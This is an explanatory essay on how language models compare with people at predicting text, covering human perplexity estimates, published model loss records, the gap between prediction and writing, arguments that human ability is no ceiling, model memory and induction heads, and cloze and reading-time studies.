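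Shlegeris and colleagues claim less in their paper's abstract than in its discussion section. In the abstract, they say only that people are consistently worse than "relatively small" models such as GPT-Neo-1.3B or GPT-2-large, and don't mention GPT-2-small. The abstract is the better guide because it leaves a margin for the problems with calibration and tokenization, and it fits Roger's later doubts about GPT-2-small.

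### Where the figure of 12 came from

A much lower estimate of human perplexity, 12, has also circulated. If it were right, people would have been much better than GPT-3 at predicting text. Shlegeris and colleagues trace it to a 2020 presentation by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which compared 12 for people with 20.5 for GPT-3. Omohundro took the human number from a 2017 paper by Xiaoyu Shen and colleagues.

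Shen and colleagues estimated human perplexity from ratings of sentences, without asking anyone to predict words. People rated sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human). For each source of sentences, the researchers divided the number rated 3 by the number rated 0. They then fitted a cubic curve relating this ratio to perplexity for their language models, the best of which was a small LSTM, an older type of neural network. They extended the curve to the ratio for human sentences, which gave an estimated human perplexity of 12.

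The curve had to extend far beyond the models that Shen and colleagues tested. A cubic has four adjustable coefficients, so curves that fit a handful of models almost equally well can differ widely outside that range. Shlegeris and colleagues reject the figure mainly for this reason.

Even a perfect curve would only have forecast the perplexity at which a model's sentences look as human as real ones, if the trend among weak models continued. That forecast concerns the quality of a model's writing and gives no information about how well people predict.

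The comparison with GPT-3 also used two different collections of text. GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5 was measured on the Penn Treebank, while the human estimate was for the One Billion Word benchmark. Shlegeris and colleagues consider this a minor problem, because GPT-2 scored only slightly worse on the benchmark than on the Treebank. Both numbers are perplexities per word, so they are not comparable with the per-token figures from the two-token game.

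In 2019, OpenAI gave another low figure for human perplexity, about 1 to 2 on a test called LAMBADA. OpenAI cited no source, and Shlegeris and colleagues suspect the figure was an educated guess based on how the test was built. LAMBADA only tests prediction of single words that depend on a broad context, so a score on it is weak evidence about perplexity on ordinary web text.

### The loss records of 2026

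Perplexity attracted new attention in November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of its base models. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to compare AI developers and inform shared safety standards. As Kaplan of Anthropic describes the proposal, each company would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross a limit only once its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Kaplan responded in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time.

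OpenAI's record covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, tested on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain, with a colleague at the evaluation organisation METR, estimated the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the losses. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, which lowers perplexity by about 2% a year. Since then the loss has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, which lowers perplexity by about 14% a year.

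*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises doubts about the data. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small, and the chart may not correct for the company's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer on average, the later models would look worse than they are. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Raschka nevertheless finds it striking how well the loss still tracks the models' apparent performance in real use.

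Neither OpenAI nor METR gives a human score on this code. The 2022 results can't be used instead, because they come from web pages and a different tokenizer, and code differs from web text in entropy. OpenAI's programmers could play the two-token game on the company's code, since they are the people most likely to predict it well. A small model would probably be better than a current one for proposing the alternatives. A current model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens, so it would rarely propose the other tokens that a programmer considers likely, and the estimate would understate the human loss even more.

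## Why predicting a text differs from writing it

GPT-2 predicted text about as well as people, and perhaps better, yet its own writing soon wandered off topic and contradicted itself. Shlegeris and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the two tasks. Writing requires finding only one reasonable continuation, while prediction requires spreading probability over every plausible one, including many that differ in ways that don't affect coherence, such as spelling or layout.

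### How a model can predict well and write badly

In the earlier example, half of all writers would continue a sentence with "sofa" and half with "couch". One hypothetical predictor is a woman who nearly always says "sofa" and assumes that everyone else does too. Another is a model that splits most of its probability evenly between the two words but leaves 2% on "giraffe".

| | "sofa" | "couch" | "giraffe" | Expected loss |
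|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 2.31 |
| Model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

The lowest possible loss here is 0.693. The model's loss is 0.02 above that and the woman's is 1.61 above it, so the model is by far the better predictor. But the woman never writes nonsense. If the model wrote by drawing words from its own probabilities, with a similar chance of an absurd word at every step, 87% of its 100-word paragraphs would contain at least one.

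The true distribution P gives "giraffe" no probability, so the model's only penalty is for the 2% missing from "sofa" and "couch". When the model writes, it samples each word from its own distribution Q, so "giraffe" appears one time in 50.

Other errors are rarer but do more damage. Suppose a character dies early in a story, and one token in every 100 depends on this fact. A model that fails to use it, and gives the right token a probability of only 0.5, has an extra loss of 0.693 at each of those positions, or about 0.007 per token on average. The model could easily reduce its loss by more than that by learning the author's punctuation habits. But a 1,000-token story would have ten tokens that depend on the death, and the model's chance of writing all ten correctly would be about one in a thousand.

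Ward A, a forum user, made a similar point in reply to Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Given the text "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", people see naming the country as the real test, but predicting "capital" after "the" counts just as much in training. Ward A concluded that GPT-2 was already better than humans at predicting almost all text except the small part that people care about. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because nobody has measured people's accuracy on those two kinds of text separately.

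### Is indistinguishable text a better standard?

Matthew Barnett, commenting on the 2022 forum post about the token game, proposed instead that a model reaches human level when people can no longer reliably tell long passages it generated from real ones. He argued that developers build language models to write, and that a model that passed this test could replace human writers. He compared this to training a robot to play tennis by imitating people. Most of us would call the robot human-level when it played as well as a person, even if it had long been better than people at predicting an expert's next muscle movement.

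One of the post's authors replied that the study was meant to compare people and models on the task the models are trained to do. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, added that models would also beat people at predicting whole articles. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the logarithm of that probability is the sum of the per-token scores on which models already beat people.

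In response, Barnett wanted to measure the average of ln P over text drawn from Q, which rewards a writer for producing what people might have written. Training instead raises the average of ln Q over text drawn from P, which rewards a model for expecting what people write. On Barnett's measure, the models of 2022 would score very badly on long articles, because their articles became incoherent in a way that no person's would. The ranking in the sofa example also reverses. The woman scores ln 0.5, or −0.693, and the model scores minus infinity, because people never write "giraffe" there.

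Shah objected that if the task is to produce text with the same distribution as human text, then people are optimal by definition and no AI system could be superhuman at it. He also doubted that he would pass Barnett's test himself, because a judge who learned from experience would notice the quirks of his style and see that he couldn't mimic much of the other writing on the internet. Barnett agreed in part, saying that a person's loss on whole sequences would be very high because nobody would think to give any probability to some kinds of text.

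Shah's objection rules out indistinguishability as a test of superhuman ability, but Barnett mainly wanted to know when models had caught up with people, and the test can still show that. It needs human judges because a program could get the highest possible average of ln P by always writing the single most probable article. A judge would catch that program as soon as the article came up a second time.

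### Errors that build up

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post set out an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that even extremely good prediction would not be enough for writing long texts. During pretraining, a model sees text that people wrote. When it writes, it continues its own earlier output as if a person had written it, and each odd choice takes the text further from anything it was trained on. The commenter gave the example of ChatGPT writing chess analysis, where at some point it would state that a queen had been captured when it hadn't. It would then continue as if the capture had happened, and its later moves would degenerate into nonsense.

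Other commenters doubted that this had to happen. One said that people also make mistakes partway through an analysis, then notice and fix them. Another pointed out that a prompt can be stranger than the reply. Hardly anyone has written a rap battle between two fictional worlds, so a request for one is already unusual text, and a model that predicts well might move back towards ordinary writing as it continues. A third suggested having ChatGPT play several games in a row to see whether its play kept getting worse.

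Models can now do long pieces of work, which would be impossible if errors always built up like this. The July 2026 newsletter essay *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* estimates that a week of access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, produces more software than a week with a full-time junior developer.

However, Fable 5 is not a base model, so its success doesn't show that prediction alone would have been enough. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) describes a later stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task, a program checks the outcome, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. The model therefore learns from text it wrote itself, including attempts where it made a mistake and recovered. LeCun assumes in his argument that a model was never trained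 on such text.

Pretraining data has also changed, because the internet is now full of text written by language models. A new model can therefore lower its loss by learning to predict how other models write. *Modern LLMs have tiny GPTs hidden inside them* (Chopra, 2026) discusses the hypothesis that a new model would do this by forming a small internal model of a language model. The hypothesis comes from two posts on the forum LessWrong, *Implications Of Predicting The Next Token* and a companion piece. Whether or not the hypothesis is right, the output of a base model trained on such text resembles its training data more than GPT-2's output resembled GPT-2's training data.

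### Why human ability is not a ceiling

Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in an essay that predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it. He was rebutting the idea that a system trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote the text.

One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Someone making such a list might pick the primes 89 and 97 and write "8633, 89, 97", which takes one multiplication. A predictor is given 8633 first and has to find the factors. Given that the list uses two-digit primes, it can try dividing by 11, 13, 17 and so on, and will succeed on the twentieth attempt, with 89.

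A predictor that can't factor has to guess. There are 21 two-digit primes, and treating them as equally likely gives a loss of ln 21, or 3.04, on the first factor. The entropy is close to zero, because 8633 has only one pair of prime factors and a list like this would give the smaller one first. A better predictor could therefore eliminate nearly all of the loss. With primes hundreds of digits long, the person making the list would still need only one multiplication, but no known method would let an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky argued that the training task still rewards abilities that the writer didn't need, though he did not expect GPT models to factor products of such large primes.

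The task is hard because of the order of the text. If the list were "89, 97, 8633", the predictor would only have to multiply. Hash functions are also much easier to compute in one direction. They quickly turn any text into a short scrambled code, and designers choose functions that nobody can practically run backwards. Anyone can make a page of hashes followed by the original texts, but a model would have to reverse the function to predict those texts.

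Yudkowsky also gave more ordinary examples. Researchers reporting an experiment copy down what they measured, but a predictor has to work out the results. Journalists describe what happened on a particular day, which perhaps no person could have predicted. Other writers spend hours or days on a text that the model has to predict with only a fixed number of layers per token.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* includes a medical version, credited to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease they don't understand. When a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, the doctors just write this down. A weak model might guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To keep improving on thousands of such histories, a model would eventually need something like a theory of the disease, which none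 of the doctors had.

Some of the loss in these cases is entropy that no predictor can remove, since measurements contain noise and patients differ. But the doctors' understanding does not limit how far a predictor can reduce the rest. A commenter, BabyBeluga, reported that skilled Google engineers had assumed large networks trained on internet text would stop at human level, but changed their minds when they heard the hash example.

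### What a limited system actually learns

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that performance on the task isn't capped at human ability, but objected to parts of his reasoning. He argued that we can infer very little about what a real system will learn from the best possible performance on its task. For example, some people try to predict winning lottery numbers. A perfect predictor would be astonishing, but we can't infer anything from that about the people who try.

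Kulveit instead considered how a predictor with limited resources would allocate them. Yudkowsky had imagined someone making up random words, and a mind so powerful that it could give a 20% probability to the next one being "mongo". Kulveit replied that a system with limited resources would probably not devote much of its capacity to text that the context marks as random, because doing so would take enormous resources and improve its predictions only slightly.

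Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point with a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games does no better than chance, so it isn't impressive, however hard perfect play is. Christiano concluded that the difficulty of the prediction task means little while models are far from the best possible performance.

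A later reviewer defended Yudkowsky's post by reading it as a claim about models of roughly human ability, not about perfect prediction. If further improvement would still lower such a model's loss, training would keep pushing it to improve. This version of the argument is better, and it fits the results of the token game, in which models outperformed the human players and performance kept improving with model size.

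But this version depends on training rewarding small improvements, and Yudkowsky's examples differ in how much it does. Hash functions are designed so that understanding them slightly better doesn't help in guessing the original text, so training can't improve the guesses gradually. Factoring rewards some partial progress. After "8633, 89", a model that has learned only how last digits multiply can predict that the other factor ends in 7. That leaves five two-digit primes and cuts the loss from 3.04 to 1.61. Case histories and experimental reports probably reward partial progress the most, because each pattern a model learns about a disease slightly improves some predictions. The everyday examples are therefore better evidence about what models will learn, although the mathematical ones prove more clearly that there is no ceiling.

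Another dispute concerned Yudkowsky's statement that GPT's task is "harder than being an actual human". Kulveit argued that this compares unlike things. Brains also predict what their senses will report, and doing that perfectly would mean understanding everything that can be understood. The physicists who discovered the Higgs boson were in effect predicting what their detectors would show. Both tasks are therefore equally hard if they must be done perfectly. A fair comparison would have to specify a level of performance, and even that may not produce a ranking, because GPT-4 and people each outperform the other at their own task. Christiano thought that matching GPT-4's loss was probably much easier than matching people at what they do.

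Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that human ability is not enough to solve GPT's task. He agreed that a broader claim, comparing the two tasks when both are performed perfectly, would be false. One reviewer accused him of retreating from a bold claim to a safe one, while others thought the safe claim was the natural reading. This exchange does not affect the conclusion that human ability is not a ceiling, which Kulveit and Christiano both accepted, but it weakens Yudkowsky's further inference that such systems would be unlikely to think as people do, which he based partly on the task being harder.

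### Playing better than the teachers

Even if a model becomes a superhuman predictor, its writing may stay at human level. The commenter titotal illustrated this with a future GPT trained only on chess games between people. To predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, it would need a brilliant understanding of chess. But it would play the moves it expected Carlsen to play, including his mistakes, and the chess program Stockfish would easily beat it.

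Tom Shlomi replied that text often gives the outcome before the events. Some game records give the winner before the moves, so a user could start a record by stating that White wins and let the model continue. Shlomi thought a good enough predictor would then play at a superhuman level. This doesn't quite follow, because White also wins when Black plays badly, and the model may predict ordinary moves from White and a blunder from Black. titotal accepted that such a model might one day beat the best human player, but thought it would still be matching patterns from human games.

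Zhang, Zhu, Saphra and colleagues tested a simpler method in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained small transformers on online chess games by players rated up to a set limit. The models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500, higher than any player whose games they had learned from. A third model, with a limit of 1,500, did not surpass the players in its training data.

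The improvement came from choosing moves at a low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly a program favours the likeliest options when it draws from a model's probabilities. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the likeliest move.

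If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% divide equally among six mistakes, a perfect predictor gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.1. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time, just as the players do. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities to 0.16 and 0.01, which raises the best move's share to 0.16/0.22, or 73%. Near zero, the share is almost 100%. Lowering the temperature favors the best move because the mistakes are split among several alternatives, just as combining many people's guesses favors a correct word when the wrong guesses are scattered.

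This works only when players make different mistakes. If 60% of them fall into the same trap, a model at low temperature falls into it every time, while the players avoid it 40% of the time. As this suggests, Zhang and colleagues found that the method needs varied training data. A vote also can't produce a strong move that hardly any of the players would consider. Stockfish can find such moves because it searches for winning moves, whether or not anyone has played them before.

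## Where the models' advantage comes from

In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) attribute the models' advantage over people to superhuman long-term and short-term memory. A model retains more of its training text than people retain of what they have read and heard. It also has access to every word of the text in front of it, while a reader soon forgets many of those words.

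### How much models read and retain

Oh and Linzen estimate that a typical English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by the age of 12. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in many languages, though Oh and Linzen mistakenly give the figure as up to 15 trillion words. At roughly four English words to five tokens, 15 trillion tokens is about 12 trillion words, or 120,000 times the child's total. A child would need 1.4 million years to take in that much at the same pace.

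Models learn many more facts from all this text than an average reader knows. To illustrate this, Oh and Linzen use a text that breaks off at "Two days later, the British astronomer Richard", where the next word is "Carrington". They compare Llama 3's five most likely next words with the five most common answers from 41 people. Llama 3 gave high probabilities to the names of astronomers, including Carrington. A reader who has never heard of him can tell that a surname comes next but has little basis for choosing one.

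A single name like this can make a large difference to the loss. Suppose a model gives "Carrington" a probability of 0.3, and a reader spreads probability evenly over 1,000 surnames. The model's surprisal is 1.2 nats and the reader's is 6.9. If one token in 100 were like this, these tokens would make the model's loss 0.057 nats per token lower than the reader's. A gap of half a bit, or 0.35 nats, would require about six such tokens in 100.

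Oh and Linzen suspect that the same advantage extends to set phrases. Most readers can finish "spill the beans", but a model has probably stored many more such expressions, from more dialects and styles of writing. It may also have stored whole documents, such as the Declaration of Independence. A model can sometimes memorise a passage that appears only a handful of times in its training data.

The token game's check for memorised pages tested only whether models did better on pages in their training data, so it does not count against this account. Carrington's name appears on many pages about solar flares, and a model trained on some of them can predict it on a page that was not in its training data.

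The evidence that this kind of knowledge distinguishes models from readers comes mostly from reading times. People slow down at words they did not expect. If a model predicts a word much better than readers do, readers will spend longer on it than the model's surprisal would suggest. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found this mismatch on proper names, and it was worse for larger models. Later work found that surprisal also predicted reading times less accurately on rare words, some of which the models may have memorised as parts of longer phrases.

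These results are correlations, names made up only a small part of the texts, and the researchers did not measure whether each reader knew the names. Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence for both halves of their account "observational and preliminary", and propose a more direct test in which researchers would time people reading sentences about real people and places, then ask them which of the facts they already knew. If the account is right, readers who know of Carrington should slow down less at his name, and their reading times should be closer to those predicted from the model's surprisal.

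### How a model copies from earlier text

A transformer's attention can reach any earlier token in its context window, which in current models can hold tens of thousands or even millions of words. The vectors stored for these tokens don't fade with time. The model still has to learn to use them, and induction heads are one way it does this. Each layer's attention part has several heads, and each head computes its own weights over the earlier tokens.

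*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) illustrates the idea with the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". Suppose the sentence has already appeared once, and the text now reads "The cat" again. In an early layer, one head gives most of its weight to the previous token and adds that token's identity to the current token's vector, so the vector for "sat" also records that "cat" came before it.

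In a later layer, the induction head compares the second "cat" with these records. The record at "sat" matches, so the head gives that position most of its attention and copies "sat" into the vector for the second "cat". This raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. If "sat" does come next, it matches the record at "on", and the head can continue this way through the sentence.

The copying also works on a surname that never appeared in training, because it doesn't depend on knowing anything about the copied word. Once "Kowalczyk" has appeared in the text as the tokens "K", "owal" and "czyk", another "K" is good evidence that "owal" comes next.

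Matching a single token is often not enough. In the cat sentence, "the" comes before both "cat" and "mat", so the most recent token doesn't determine which should follow. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) also gives the examples of "San" and "New", which can each have several successors within one text. To handle such cases, a head has to use more of the context.

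The same researchers tested whether models depend on these heads. They gave models made-up token sequences that a model could learn to predict only from the context, then set the output of every induction head to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. A model with 3 billion weights became much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little or no difference. This is causal evidence that induction heads do the copying, at least on artificial sequences.

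### People and GPT-2 on repeated passages

Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, compared this kind of recall with people's. They took five passages of roughly 40 to 100 words from transcripts of spoken stories and presented each one two to four times in a row. The 100 participants, recruited online, saw the words one at a time for 0.4 seconds each. About every 13 words, the display stopped and showed the last ten words, and the participant had ten seconds to type the next one. Participants knew that passages would repeat, but not where.

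GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of 12 heads each, predicted the same passages. The researchers first retrained it slightly to work with whole words, as the participants did. On the first presentation, GPT-2 and the participants were about equally accurate. The participants improved modestly with each repetition, while GPT-2 was almost perfect from the second presentation on.

For one passage, Vaidya and colleagues also compared accuracy word by word. The correlation between the model's accuracy and people's was 0.87 on the first presentation, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. They conclude that people and the model use very different memory mechanisms. The fall in the correlation is weak evidence for that, because when the model gets nearly every word right, its accuracy hardly varies between words, which leaves little for people's accuracy to correlate with. The difference in accuracy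 is better evidence. With a 65-word passage, participants had to recall a word from at least 26 seconds earlier and often failed.

The researchers then looked at GPT-2's attention weights. From layer 6 onwards, some heads gave high weight to the token that had followed the current word the last time it appeared. For the 65-word passage, this token was 64 positions back. During the third presentation, the heads also gave weight to the corresponding token in the first presentation, 129 positions back.

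To make GPT-2 more like people, Vaidya and colleagues gave its attention a bias towards recent words. Before the model turned its attention scores into weights, they added a term to the score of each token k positions back:

bias = α × k^(−c)

Because c is positive, the bias shrinks as a power of the distance, which is also how human memory tends to decay. With α = 0.373 and c close to 1, the previous word gets a bonus of about 0.37 and a word 64 positions back gets less than 0.01. The researchers chose α and c for each head in one layer by fitting the model's accuracy to human accuracy on one passage, then tested the result on the other four.

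Putting the bias in layer 6 raised the model's correlation with people by 0.2 on repeated presentations and lowered it by about 0.03 on first presentations. But it also increased perplexity on ordinary stories without repetition by more than 40%. The researchers preferred to put the bias in layer 9, which brought the model closest to people on repeated text and raised perplexity by only about 15%.

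Vaidya and colleagues suggest that at least part of GPT-2's general skill at prediction comes from superhuman recall. The rise in perplexity is consistent with this but doesn't show how much of the skill comes from recall. The bias in layer 6 shifted attention towards the current token and away from every other pattern the researchers tracked, so it may have damaged more than copying. Applying the bias to early layers, where they had found no induction heads, also made the model somewhat more human-like. They did not try switching off only the induction heads, which would have been a cleaner test.

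### Losing track of the subject

Human memory can also fail within a single sentence. One example is "The report that the doctor who the diplomat mistrusted cured the patient was surprising." The diplomat mistrusted the doctor, the doctor cured the patient, and the report of the cure was surprising. By the time readers reach "was", many have lost track of the report.

In *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure*, Hahn, Futrell and colleagues (2022) timed people as they chose, word by word, between the true next word and one that made no sense. In an experiment with 100 people, choosing the final verb took 217 milliseconds longer when the sentence had three nested subjects than when it had two. When the researchers asked other people to complete sentences that began this way, some left out a verb and wrote, for example, "mistrusted was surprising".

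A reader who remembered every word would expect the final verb, because the sentence isn't complete without it. GPT-2 has every word available, and its surprisal did not predict where people slowed down. Hahn and colleagues combined GPT-2's probabilities with a simulated memory that kept only about 10 of the last 20 words and was more likely to lose older and more common words. If the memory loses "that", for instance, "The report that the doctor" could have been "The report by the doctor", which needs one fewer verb. With this memory, the final verb became more surprising in more deeply nested sentences, as it was for people.

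The simulation also predicted that people would find the last verb easier if the sentence began with "The fact" instead of "The report". In English Wikipedia, "that" follows "the fact" about 70% of the time and "the report" only about 0.7% of the time, so a reader who has forgotten the "that" can more easily infer it after "the fact". In the experiment, people were 166 milliseconds faster with "fact".

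Recent models also answer questions about nested sentences more accurately than people do. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, used sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" and asked questions such as who the student liked. People answered 32.3% of these questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 98% correctly. However, the participants saw each word for less than half a second, could not look back and had five seconds to answer. They would probably have done much better with the sentences on paper. GPT-5 has also had a great deal of training beyond next-token prediction.

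GPT-5's lead was smaller on garden-path sentences, which are easy to misread at first. After reading "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", people often say that the man hunted the deer. Across four types of these sentences, GPT-5 averaged 46.8% and people 25.8%. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that nested sentences are hard because they strain memory, while garden-path sentences require readers to discard an interpretation. This would explain why a better memory helps less with garden-path sentences, but the researchers say the conjecture still needs testing.

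Models can also struggle with nested clauses. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes earlier transformers that were almost perfect on short nested sentences but fell below chance when three extra words separated the inner subject from its verb. In a later test, a small model with two examples in its prompt did at least as well as people, and a large one beat them on almost all the nested structures. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested six models on up to six levels of nesting. As the levels increased, the models became less accurate and relied more on which answer was plausible.

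Agreement errors are weaker evidence for the memory account. In "The key to the cabinets are rusty", the verb should be "is", but the plural "cabinets" misleads people into writing "are" or overlooking the mistake. Oh and Linzen say that transformers make such errors much less often than people. They cite Arehalli and Linzen (2024), *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, but the results in that paper are more mixed.

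Arehalli and Linzen gave GPT-2 the beginnings of sentences from earlier experiments on people. They rescaled its probabilities for "is" and "are" to sum to one and used the wrong verb's share as the error rate. In one experiment, GPT-2's error rates ranged from 1.2% to 7.7% across conditions, while people's highest rate was somewhat higher but below 15%. In another, with beginnings such as "The threat to the presidents of the company", GPT-2's rates ranged from 1.9% to 9.2% and people's from about 1.3% to 9.6%. Older recurrent networks, which compress the preceding text into a single vector, often made errors in more than half of the trials with a misleading noun.

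Nouns other than the subject also distort other transformers' predictions about verbs, but not always in the sentences where they mislead people. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested eleven transformers on sentences such as "The slogan on the posters were designed". The plural "posters" lowered the models' surprisal at the incorrect "were" by 2.4 bits on average, and people also have less difficulty with the error in such sentences. When the misleading noun was outside a relative clause that contained the subject and verb, the models' results differed from one another and none reproduced the human pattern.

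### A better memory or a different method

A better memory need not mean a different way of reading. If a woman playing the token game could look up any fact and any earlier line of the text before each guess, she would score higher, but she might still interpret the sentences and choose among likely words just as before. The simulation by Hahn and colleagues made the opposite change: taking words away from GPT-2 produced some of the difficulties people have. This is compatible with an algorithm match, but it is evidence only about outputs, because the simulation used GPT-2's probabilities regardless of how GPT-2 computed them.

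Copying seems more likely to reflect a difference in method, although the underlying operation may resemble human recall. Nobody can read a few thousand words once and then continue the text exactly from any point, whereas a transformer can assign probabilities close to one to a sequence it has already seen. In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) compared induction heads with a standard model of how people recall lists of words. In that model, remembering one item tends to bring back the items next to it, especially the one after it. Ji-An and colleagues found that the heads behaved similarly and worked in a similar way. On this view, people also retrieve what came next last time, but far less reliably and over much shorter stretches of text.

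Long-range recall can't explain much of the gap in the two-token game, because the passages were short and players could reread them on the screen. Short-term memory should matter more in ordinary reading, especially of long texts with many characters.

That leaves more of the models' advantage to be explained by long-term memory, the players' poor calibration and their unfamiliarity with tokens. Yet GPT-2-small also beat people in that game, and such a small model can't store nearly as many facts as Llama 3. It was still trained on far more text than any player had read. Arehalli and Linzen put its training data at roughly 40 gigabytes, which is close to seven billion words, or almost 70 times the child's total. A small model could learn from that much text how often each possible continuation follows a common phrase, which would improve its predictions on nearly every line, not just at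 names like Carrington's.

One way to test this would be to train a model on no more text than a person has read. Oh and Linzen point to the BabyLM Challenge, in which teams train language models on at most 100 million words. If models like these still beat people in the token game, the amount of training text could not be the main reason for their advantage.

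## Whether better predictors make human-like predictions

Whether language models' predictions become more human-like as the models get better at predicting text depends on the measure. Larger models more closely match the words people use to finish a sentence. But how long people spend reading each word usually fits the predictions of small or briefly trained models better than those of large ones. Both measures compare only outputs, not how the model or the person arrives at a prediction.

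### Larger models come closer to people's guesses

Psychologists have used the cloze task to measure how predictable a word is since 1953. People read an unfinished sentence and supply the next word, and the share of people who give a word is its cloze probability. If 60 of 100 people continued "He hated bees and feared encountering a" with "hive", the cloze probability of "hive" would be 0.6. A model does well on the cloze task if it gives high probabilities to the words that many people choose, because the task, unlike the token game, has no correct answer.

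Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used 3,085 unfinished sentences, each with answers from at least 100 people. Most were seven to ten words long. Psychologists had written them for experiments, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The models came from Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes with the same training text, and had between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights. For the sentence about bees, these were the most common answers and the likeliest next tokens:

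| Rank | People | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hive | swarm | swarm |
| 2 | swarm | bee | bee |
| 3 | bee | h | new |
| 4 | nest | was | pest |
| 5 | wasp | colony | h |

The fragments "h" and "was" may be the beginnings of "hive" and "wasp". If so, the larger model's list includes four of the five answers people gave, and the smaller model's includes three.

Across all the sentences, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on text with no duplicate documents matched people best. Its ranking of people's answers had a correlation of 0.48 with the ranking by how often people gave them, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The match generally improved with model size. Longer training helped less and less, and the match declined at the longest training times.

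The model also gave popular answers far too little probability, assigning around 25% to words that about 75% of people chose. With 100 answers per sentence, the margin of error on a 75% share is about nine percentage points, so sampling error can't explain a 50-point gap. The true gap may be larger, because the researchers counted only the first token of each answer, and the model's probability for "h" covers "hornet" as well as "hive". Rescaling the model's probabilities to cover only words people gave did not remove the shortfall.

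Jacobs and Grobol think larger models match people better because they depend less on short runs of words. To test this, they built a 5-gram model, which predicts a word from counts of what followed the previous four words in Wikipedia. The 5-gram model's predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with those of the 70-million-weight Pythia model, 0.44 with those of the 2.8-billion-weight one, and 0.18 with people's answers.

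The researchers also say that larger models choose words closer in meaning to people's answers, but the evidence is weak. For each word, they found the 20 words most similar to it, once using the model's completions and once using people's, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap rose only from 48.7% for the 70-million-parameter model to 49.8% for one 40 times as large.

### From surprisal to reading time

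Surprisal theory, which the linguists John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, links prediction to reading time. In this theory, a word's difficulty is proportional to its surprisal. Each halving of a word's probability adds one bit of surprisal, so each should add the same amount of reading time. Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that one bit of GPT-2's surprisal adds about two milliseconds. At that rate, a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 would take about 20 milliseconds longer to read than a word that was certain. In the strong form of the theory, rarity, complex grammar and ambiguity slow readers only by making words less predictable.

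Researchers measure reading times in two main ways. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word, and the computer records the time between presses. Eye trackers record how long the eyes rest on each word of an ordinary page.

To score a language model, researchers first predict these times by regression from simple properties such as the word's length and its position in the sentence. They then add the model's surprisal to the regression and measure how much the log-likelihood rises, which means how much more probable the regression makes the observed times. For a simple regression with normally distributed errors, the gain is

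ΔLL = (n/2) ln(s₀²/s₁²)

where n is the number of reading times, and s₀² and s₁² are the error variances without and with surprisal. If surprisal reduces the error variance by 0.1% in a set of 100,000 reading times, the gain is 50. A large gain can therefore come from a small effect, and gains are comparable only on the same data. Most studies use a more elaborate regression that also allows for differences between readers, but the score works the same way.

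### The fit rises and then falls

Until about 2022, studies found that the better a language model predicted text, the better its word probabilities predicted human reading times. Studies of newer and larger models then found the opposite. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best...* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) showed how both findings could be right by testing saved copies of the Pythia models from many points in their training.

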